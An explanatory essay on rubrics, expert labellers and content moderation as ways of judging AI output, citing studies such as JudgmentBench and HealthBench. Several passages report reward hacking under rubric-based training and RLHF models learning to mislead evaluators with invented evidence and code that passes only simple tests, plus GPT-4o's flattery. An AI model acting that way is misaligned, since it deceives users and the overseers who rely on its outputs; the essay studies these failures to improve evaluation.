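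In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas with randomly chosen weights beat expert judges on average, provided that each weight had the right sign. Giving every variable the same weight worked better still. One reason is that an expert may weigh the same facts differently on different days, while a formula weighs them the same way every time.

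*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* stresses that this research is about how to combine information. The inputs can be subjective, such as an interviewer's score, and experts are still needed to decide which inputs are worth having. A rubric works in roughly the same way, since a person or a model judges each criterion and the scores are added up to produce the verdict. Dawes's result also suggests that it rarely matters much whether a criterion is worth 7 points or 8, and that leaving one out is a bigger problem.

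The analogy has limits. Meehl and Grove could compare predictions with what later happened, but nobody can check most rubrics this way, because no later event reveals that a legal answer deserved 26 points. Training also shapes an AI model to fit the rubric, whereas the students and patients weren't adapting to the formula. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* cautions that many reviews combine finance, medicine, psychology and education, which makes it hard to know what they imply for a particular clinic. It adds that simple rules of thumb, which people may use in their heads, have sometimes outperformed statistical models.

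Meehl gave the classic example of when to ignore a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. An oversight pipeline needs a way to handle such exceptions, and the obvious one is to let experts override the rubric.

Experts often see exceptions to a rule where there are none. *Ecological Engineering* retells a case from the journalist Malcolm Gladwell about a rule for deciding whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. The rule was more accurate than experienced physicians. Even physicians who accepted this overrode the rule when they thought it was obviously wrong, and in most of those cases the physicians were wrong. A company that allows overrides should therefore record how they turn out.

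### When is an expert's hunch worth trusting?

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and others who make good decisions at speed, expected to disagree about intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had a long time to learn them with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is only weak evidence that an intuition is right. A nurse who looks after premature babies can learn to sense an infection before the test results arrive, but someone who picks stocks or forecasts politics decades ahead can practise for a lifetime without acquiring the skill.

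Some review work meets both conditions. An engineer who checks AI-written code soon finds out whether it runs, and many bugs recur. But a worker who compares two chatbot answers picks one and never hears whether it later misled a user. After ten thousand comparisons, the worker will be faster and may have learned what supervisors like, but will have had little chance to learn which answers are true.

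Other jobs meet only one of the two conditions. A red-teamer usually sees at once whether an attack has worked, but the next model may fail in different ways. A lawyer who reviews a brief may wait years for a ruling, and the ruling also depends on the facts and the judge. The OpenAI testers' hunch that the new GPT-4o felt off deserved weight to the extent that they had tried earlier models and found out which of their worries came true.

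A company can partly control the second condition by sending reviewers the results of appeals and telling them about errors that surfaced later. Without that feedback, a reviewer's years of service aren't good evidence of expertise, and a rubric is probably the safer choice if somebody knows enough to write one.

### The same checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Checklists can also help experts by stopping them from forgetting things they know. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check whether antibiotics are due, and count the sponges before anyone leaves the room.

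*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist, and 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of complications in hospital fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Health systems around the world adopted the checklist.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

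The Ontario data rule out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw, but they are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, so the checklist may still help. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and neither study had a randomised control group, which may explain some of the difference. The way the checklist was introduced may also have mattered. Haynes's hospitals had joined a research project, with local teams who introduced the checklist to the staff, while Ontario's were responding to a province-wide policy. A surgical team can tick all 19 boxes without reading the items out and listening to the answers, and the form will look the same as if they had. An AI company that orders its reviewers to fill in a rubric likewise can't tell from the completed form whether they considered each item.

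### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Most comparisons of rules with judgement also change who does the judging. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *JudgmentBench* by having the same lawyers use both methods. They recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience, 11 from two large American firms and 40 through the data company Snorkel AI.

The 30 tasks were typical of work at a large commercial firm, such as redrafting an indemnity clause or finding the weak points in an opponent's motion. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, prompting it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. They therefore knew the quality ranking in advance, without relying on either method under test. Claude wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level, so that no single draft could decide the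 result.

On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against an existing expert-written rubric or saw them in pairs and picked the better one each time. The lawyers alternated between methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

| | Comparing pairs | Using the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
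| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match with the intended order, and 0 means no relation. The first row looks much more dramatic than the second because pooling comparisons magnifies a small advantage, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If 17 independent voters are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time. In the data, the pooled comparisons put the two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair.

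Even when averaged across lawyers, rubric scores put two quality levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Adding more lawyers evens out the scatter in their marks, but it can't reveal a difference in quality that the criteria don't pick up. When Yang and colleagues compared levels on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, meaning that the excellent answer and the intermediate one had both met the criterion or both failed it.

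Differences in length make it hard to conclude from these results that companies should drop rubrics and ask experts which answer they prefer. The better answer in a pair was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and the excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. A lawyer could have got a nearly perfect score by always picking the longer answer.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons they had already made. This time the worse answer had been regenerated to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To split the original advantage into length (L) and everything else (Q), they assumed that length helps the longer answer by the same amount in both rounds:

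before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time. That isn't far above the rubric's 54.2%, although the follow-up used a different mix of pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too. The length effect may not all be bias, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions and the regenerated answers may have been better than the originals.

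Yang and colleagues also used existing rubrics, which had been written for the tasks rather than to detect the six qualities they varied. Rubrics designed to detect those qualities might have done better. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness.

Among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience, comparisons beat rubrics by only 5 percentage points, against about 19 points among those with four to seven years. The most senior lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order just 55.7% of the time. They may have paid less attention to length or had their own ideas about what makes a good memo. The pattern by seniority isn't solid, because on rank correlation the gap was smallest among the least experienced lawyers, of whom there were very few.

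Everyone in the experiment was a lawyer, so it tests how much discretion to give lawyers, not whether a company needs them. Even on the question of discretion, the two methods produce different information. A comparison shows which answer was better, but a developer who wants to fix the worse one needs to know what was wrong with it, which a rubric records.

The eight AI graders that Yang and colleagues tried also did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order 89.0% of the time when comparing answers and 46.5% when using the rubric, which is worse than guessing. An AI grader that favored long answers would also do well on these comparisons. Penalties caused part of GPT-5.4's trouble with the rubric. Better answers earned more positive points, but they also lost more for supposed errors, and the losses grew faster than the gains.

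### Clearer rules can produce agreement on the wrong answer

When reviewers disagree about a rubric, the natural response is to clarify it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this on a panel of five AI judges from three companies. They split each rubric into small clauses and had another model rewrite the ones the judges disagreed on most. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses. They didn't use the human ratings in the rewriting, so those ratings could serve as an independent check.

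The judges scored news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue. On the summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, from a starting point of 0.577, on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for larger panels. Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect on agreement, so the method had identified the right clauses to edit for that purpose. But the judges came no closer to the human experts. The estimated change was −0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.03.

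On the medical conversations and the dialogues, the rewriting didn't clearly improve either kind of agreement. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with humans slightly less after the disputed clauses were clarified than after the control edits, though the differences were small enough to be chance.

The new wording made one reading of the summary rubric more common, but nothing in the procedure favoured the reading the human experts had in mind. A manager tracking only the agreement score would have counted the change as an improvement.

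### What happens when a model trains on the checklist

Developers also use rubrics to train models, as rewards in place of the single score from a reward model. The model writes several answers to a question, an AI judge checks each against the rubric, and the weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets becomes its reward. This extends reinforcement learning to medicine or law, where no program can check the answer. Developers can also see which criteria earned the points.

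In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that training a model against a rubric can go wrong. One is that the judge misapplies the rubric. They trained a small model on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three much stronger models re-mark its answers. Of the criteria the weak judge had newly begun to credit, the three models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. The weak judge had often given credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a passage that was merely on the right topic. When a stronger judge was used in training, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

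The other fault is in the rubric, and a better judge doesn't fix it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel of top models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

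The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might ramble or mislead. The trained model met more of the criteria for what an answer should contain (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for what it should avoid or get right.

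*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding up scores for separate criteria. If a medical rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and one of them is to tell the user to go to hospital now, an answer that omits this but meets the other nine scores 90%. Dawes's sums worked well for prediction, but training pushes a model toward the points that are easiest to earn, and a reminder to drink water is easier to add than a correct diagnosis. When the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases, inserting the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9.

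As expected from those numbers, training raised the model's score on detailed criteria like those it had trained on, from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

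Changing how the score was calculated helped, but shortening the answers by 42% didn't. The researchers put the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the example with ten criteria, using two groups of five would cut the score of the answer that left out the hospital advice from 90% to 50%. Grouping alone, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model's cautious answers left out most of what the detailed rubrics required.

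AI models did all the marking in both of these training studies, and the models being trained were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems. But the incentive comes from the reward and doesn't depend on a model's size.

Researchers have also begun to work on the rubrics themselves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step of training, so the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have AI models write the rubrics and then look for gaps in them. One model writes deliberately bad answers that the draft rubric might let through. Another lists what is wrong with an answer after seeing it and the question but not the rubric, so that it can find problems the rubric leaves out. The problems it lists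 become new criteria.

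## Who should label the data that trains AI models?

Rubrics and reward models are both based on people's judgments of what makes a good answer. In 2019, OpenAI paid generalist contractors for those judgments. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

### OpenAI's first labellers

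For an early experiment with RLHF on text, OpenAI's researchers sent instructions and about 100 example comparisons to Scale AI, a company that supplies labellers. The labellers picked the best of four texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with the labellers 38% of the time on which text had the right sentiment and 46% of the time on which was the best summary. Picking at random would give 25% agreement.

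The summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. Labellers rated its summaries highly, possibly because copying is an easy way to keep a summary accurate. The researchers called it "perilous" to use the same people to train and then judge a model, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in their labelling.

The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), went better. Labellers chose between two summaries and agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, as often as the researchers agreed with one another. By this measure, the labellers could stand in for the researchers. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least didn't help.

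For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Those who passed agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened group did. This doesn't show that the test failed, because the sensitive labellers it was meant to find may well disagree more.

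The team also stopped asking labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much guesswork about how somebody might use it. It replaced that question with narrower ones that generalist contractors could answer, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

### The turn to professionals

Around 2025 the labs began to worry that more of this kind of data would not improve their models much further. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result. Nobody has such a test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the labs have spent billions of dollars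 to have professionals write down what good work looks like.

The article follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who says she lost her content marketing job to ChatGPT. She joined a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed detailed criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took hours. On her next project, Katya rated existing conversations on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone, which is much the same work the early contractors did. So the new vendors don't always give the professionals they recruit work that requires professional expertise.

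In November 2025, Mercor paid its professionals over $1.5 million a day, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day, or 20 minutes' work at the attorneys' rate of $400 an hour, so their rate is far from typical. The November listings ranged from $20 to $185 an hour at Mercor and went up to $1,000 an hour at its competitor Surge AI, which sought start-up chief executives and venture capitalists.

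The vendors also compete on credentials. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists, according to passages from the same investigation reproduced by beSpacific. The job listings also ask for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks. The clerks count as experts here because they know what goes wrong at a rental counter, which most people don't.

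One Friday night in September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, laid off at least 500 members of its annotation team and said it would increase its team of specialist tutors by "10X", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). The cuts fell on generalists and removed a third of the 1,500-person team, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports. In early 2026 xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians to teach its chatbot, Grok. By June it had paused that hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The team still included hundreds of experts when it got a new head a few days later, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports. The pause might mean that the specialists were disappointing, but the budget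 or the change in management could equally explain it.

The labs' spending shows that they expect experts to be worth the money, but outsiders can't easily check whether experts produce better models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. He adds that nobody outside the labs knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than AI.

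The expense is easier to estimate. InstructGPT's reward model used labellers' rankings for about 33,000 prompts. If a labeller needs five minutes to rank the answers to one prompt, the whole set takes 2,750 hours. That costs $55,000 at $20 an hour and $1.1 million at $400 an hour. Experts are also harder to book. Lambert says that buyers must schedule labelling weeks ahead in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding. This lead time is a problem because preference labels work best on answers from the model in training, and that model keeps changing.

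### What a lay labeller can't see

*Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* (Palazzolo) gives a good example of a question for experts. OpenAI asked scores of people with biology PhDs to summarise the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring the effects of many variants on gene expression in parallel. A generalist contractor shown two such summaries could say which is clearer and look up any method that sounds dubious. But they wouldn't notice if the best method were missing, because nothing on the page would prompt them to look for it.

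The choice of labeller can change which system wins even in translation, which seems closer to everyday skill. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate translations from a 2020 competition, where crowd workers had ranked some machine translations level with or above human ones. The professionals saw the whole document and marked each error by type and severity. Major errors usually carried a penalty of five points and minor errors a penalty of one. Using this method, the professionals produced a substantially different ranking, with human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' judgements better than the crowd did.

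A fluent sentence that reverses the meaning of the original looks fine to anyone who reads it quickly. Translators using the error typology have to look for such errors. The typology mattered in addition to the reviewers' expertise, because professionals who only gave each translation a simple score didn't find the same large gap between human and machine translations.

The translation systems in that study are out of date, but the method caught on, and researchers have since looked for cheaper versions. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators highlight major and minor errors without classifying them, then give an overall score. On English-to-German translation, this worked about as well as the full typology, took less time, and didn't need specialists in classifying errors. So some of what looked like expertise in 2021 was the habit of marking errors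 before giving a score, which a company can teach.

Machines have also taken over some of the scoring, with mixed results. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared a three-year-old model built to grade translations with the much larger GPT-4o, using pairs of translations that were close in quality. On translations from English into Chinese, the older model picked the version people had rated higher 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. On translations from Chinese into English, it did so only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o.

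Missed errors do more damage when the labels train a model, because the model can learn to make the kinds of errors that labellers miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing them, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

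After training, the models cherry-picked or invented evidence on the reading questions and argued consistently for the wrong answer. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try but failed on other inputs. Nobody had asked for this behavior, but the training only rewarded answers that seemed right.

The programming evaluators could program but didn't have enough time, so hiring experts alone wouldn't have solved the problem. A lawyer with three minutes to review a forty-page contract would also have too little time, and a company paying that lawyer $400 an hour has a reason to keep the review that short.

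Wen and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, and their result doesn't show how often a current model would mislead a careful expert. Later work with AI judges found a similar pattern. In 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model against a rubric, and it met more of the criteria while becoming less factually correct. Together with GPT-4o's flattery, this suggests that any judge with a predictable weakness can be misled, not only hurried people.

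### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree with one another. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, drew on 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some of them judged whether chatbot answers met criteria that other physicians had already approved, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with one another and with those of an AI grader, GPT-4.1. The grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. On five of the seven themes, the grader agreed with the physicians more closely than the average physician did.

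In the same project, physicians tried to improve on answers that models had written. By the benchmark's own scoring, they improved answers from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models. Experts could still say what a good answer needed even when they could no longer write a better one.

In mental health, much can depend on which expert a company asks. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tests safety checks for chatbots against the labels of two raters. The raters differed on 52 items, and the more experienced rater's label became the reference for those. They disagreed on whether a check was relevant in 38 of the items, on severity in 34 and on category in 13, with some overlap.

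Under the reference labels, 18 of 94 items were crises, compared with 26 under the second rater's labels. On another check, an AI judge missed 15.4% of the real problems (two of 13) under the reference labels and 5.6% (one of 18) under the second rater's, although its verdicts were identical in both cases. The small counts also make the percentages look more different than they are.

Both raters had accepted the seniority rule beforehand, and a study needs some way to settle ties. But seniority doesn't show who was right about the extra crises. In *JudgmentBench*, the most experienced lawyers matched the intended order of quality less often than their juniors.

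Some of the raters' disagreement was easy to fix. On the check with the two miss rates, every disagreement in the pilot came from two questions of definition, which a clinician later answered in writing. In settling one definition, the raters decided that a number still counts if somebody quotes it only to argue against a target.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist relabelled the study's questions for safety without seeing the original labels. Both radiologists understood the rule about contradictions the same way, but they differed on how strong a contradiction had to be before they applied the label.

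A company that pays for expert labels should therefore find out why two experts differ before it decides who is wrong:

| Why they differ | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| One of them overlooked something | A dangerous drug interaction | Pointing it out |
| The rule is unclear | A number quoted to argue against a target | Clarifying the rule |
| They draw the line in different places | The two radiologists | Deciding whether misses or false alarms are worse |
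| They want different things | How bluntly to tell a patient bad news | Nothing, so keep both labels |

Only the overlooked drug interaction is an error, but a majority vote treats all four cases as errors and leaves the disagreement out of the reward model's training data. The easiest way to tell the cases apart is to show each expert the other's reason and see who changes their mind. That roughly doubles the work on disputed items, but it's wasteful to pay a doctor for a verdict and discard the explanation.

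### Whose taste?

An oncologist can tell whether a chatbot has described a treatment correctly, but a frightened patient decides whether they want the survival figures in the first sentence. Comedians probably know better than anyone why a joke isn't working, but a joke works if the audience laughs. When xAI hires comedians to make Grok funnier, it gets their taste as well as their craft, and users may want Grok to be funny without sharing the comedians' taste.

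Even ordinary rating criteria contain choices of this kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, but if a company averages their scores, the result doesn't measure any single quality. Hiring only doctors might raise agreement, but mainly because doctors tend to mean the same thing by "helpful", and their patients may mean something else.

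On some questions the relevant expertise comes from belonging to a group. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) argues that what counts as a harmful image depends on the community it portrays, and it uses separate error types for each of two communities. Three annotators per community first labelled 100 images. They agreed so well that a single annotator labelled each image in the full set of 1,200 per community. This high agreement on community-specific questions suggests that some apparent noise in general harm labels is a mixture of different standards, but it doesn't settle which standard a chatbot with a billion users should follow.

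Katya's second project shows how casually companies can settle such questions. Many of the conversations she rated seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She could judge whether the chatbot's English was correct, but the learners would have been better judges of whether its tone was encouraging or condescending. They would presumably also have cost less.

Still, a good argument for consulting experts is that people's immediate preferences can be bad for them, as users showed when they clicked thumbs-up on GPT-4o's flattery. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A therapist who has watched clients for years may know that constant reassurance makes some kinds of anxiety worse. Users don't necessarily know about such consequences, which justifies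 giving the therapist a say on reassurance, but not on matters of taste such as how many exclamation marks to use.

The same medical answer may need two kinds of labeller. A doctor can judge whether the advice is safe and complete, while people like the intended users can say whether they understood it and would want to read it. If a company asks the doctor for only one overall score, it can't tell whether a low score means the advice was dangerous or the doctor found the answer too chatty.

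### "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100

Everything so far depends on labellers having an opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this by looking for people who had rated the same thing more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of scored chatbot conversations. One annotator scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In it, a user said hello, and the chatbot said hello back and offered to help.

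In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for essentially the same thing. Among ratings of equivalent prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues explain this with two ideas from research on opinion surveys. A non-attitude is an answer someone without a view gives because the form requires one. A constructed preference is a view someone makes up on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where people had changed their score for an identical exchange by at least 15 points,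 and attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

The errors in PluriHarms leaned one way rather than cancelling out, which makes them matter more. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

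Dropping inconsistent annotators can easily reverse a small panel's label. Suppose three of five annotators call a prompt harmless and two call it harmful. If two of the three have contradicted themselves elsewhere and the company drops them, the label becomes harmful by two votes to one, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new about the prompt.

The 18.6% therefore measures how much the labels depend on who stays in the pool, not how many of the original labels were wrong. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A company that filters its annotators this way may end up with a stricter model without intending to. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

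They also looked for traits that would identify inconsistent annotators in advance. Demographics, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, which persisted even among people who passed attention checks. Screening people by these traits therefore wouldn't help much, and methods that give reliable reviewers more votes need evidence from the labels themselves. The simplest way to get that evidence is to ask people the same question again a week later, perhaps in different words. Repeating one item in twenty adds about 5% to the cost.

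A $400-an-hour attorney should get the same test. Professional training probably helps with legal questions, where an attorney can draw on remembered knowledge. It's less likely to give an attorney a stable opinion on how warmly a chatbot should greet users. The test doesn't detect consistent errors, so someone who always uses the wrong definition or always misses the same kind of error will pass easily.

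### When the labeller asks a chatbot

Some labels come from a language model rather than the labeller. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a detector for machine-written text that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a later experiment, reported an estimate of about 30%. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to do so, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half.

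These were writing tasks from the early days of ChatGPT, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common the practice is now. Workers who only click on the better of two answers produce no text for a detector to examine.

Professionals also use AI to do the work they were hired for. *The Newest Gig Economy* (The Lowdown Blog, 2026) reports that Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and that its spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them doing so. An expert paid by the hour for long written critiques has an obvious temptation to use a chatbot, and may also believe that its critique is better. That may be true on some tasks, but a company can get a chatbot's critique for a few cents without hiring an expert.

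To catch labellers who copy from a chatbot, a company can mix in some items that popular chatbots get wrong and an attentive professional gets right. Labellers who copy will tend to repeat the chatbot's mistakes. Checking how often labellers agree won't catch them, because ten who consult the same chatbot will agree with one another while giving the company little more than one opinion.

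## What happens when content moderation is run by detailed rules?

Content moderators apply a written policy to one post after another, and platforms mostly don't want their opinions, whereas AI companies ask labellers for theirs. Many moderators work for outside contractors, though Meta began moving more of this work to AI in 2026.

### One post in the queue

In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Newton describes the working day of Miguel (a pseudonym), who moderated Facebook and Instagram posts for the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona. One post in the article reads "Autistic people should be sterilized".

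A post like this reaches a moderator because a user reported it or software flagged it. Facebook's software sent posts to people when it was less certain about them, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). People therefore tend to get the hard cases. *Inside content moderation* (2025), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, notes that the posts left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing.

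Miguel followed a short decision tree. He first had to decide whether the post attacked a group of people, which it did by calling for autistic people to be sterilised. He then had to decide whether the attack concerned a protected characteristic. Race and gender counted as protected but autism didn't, so he left the post up, although he found it offensive. He would have had to remove "Men should be sterilized". When he removed a post, he also had to select the right reason, and a correct removal for the wrong reason counted against him.

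He spent less than 30 seconds on each item and judged up to 400 a day. If he was unsure, he could raise his hand, and a "subject matter expert" who earned $1 an hour more would walk over to help. But this took time, and managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

Each week, Facebook picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions at random for a second Cognizant employee to audit. The auditor used the same policy, so they should also have left up the post about autistic people.

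A user who objects to a decision can appeal to the platform and, in the European Union, to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether the platform followed its own policies, including exceptions based on human rights (*Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026). An appeal against Miguel's decision might well fail at both stages, because he followed the policy. The post would then stay up until Facebook changed the rule, even if all three reviewers disliked it.

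Facebook changed its rules almost daily. "I hate all men" had always been a violation, but in January 2019 moderators learned they should consider a user's recent romantic upheaval, so "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" could stay up.

### Why moderators don't get to use their discretion

*CoPE*, the paper about a small AI model that applies written policies, explains why platforms work this way. Their policy and escalation teams know the company's priorities and can use judgement in odd cases, but they are slow. Online content is so plentiful and repetitive that careful examination is worthwhile for only a tiny fraction of posts. A platform may earn a great deal in total but very little from each post, so it can't spend much on judging each one.

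Front-line moderators and machines make nearly all the other decisions. Platforms write their rules as "black and white codes" that require as little personal judgement as possible, so that different moderators reach the same decision on the same post.

Consistency also matters for training classifiers, the models that flag or remove posts automatically. Platforms train them to predict what a human moderator would decide. If that decision depends on which moderator reviews the post, similar posts will get conflicting labels, and the classifier can't learn a stable pattern from them.

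The drawback is that the rules keep growing. Policy writers can't tell moderators to use common sense, so they try to write down each new exception, along with instructions on when to escalate. Facebook's moderators had the public rules, a longer internal version and another 15,000 words of commentary called "Known Questions", and could read little of this material in 30 seconds.

*CoPE* has two lead authors who work for Zentropi, the company behind the model, so they have a commercial interest in describing moderation as rule-following that a machine could do. Newton's account from inside Cognizant, written years earlier without that interest, describes much the same system.

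### 1,500 items in a shift

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India about how they make decisions. The moderators routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Miguel took a week to make about 1,500 decisions.

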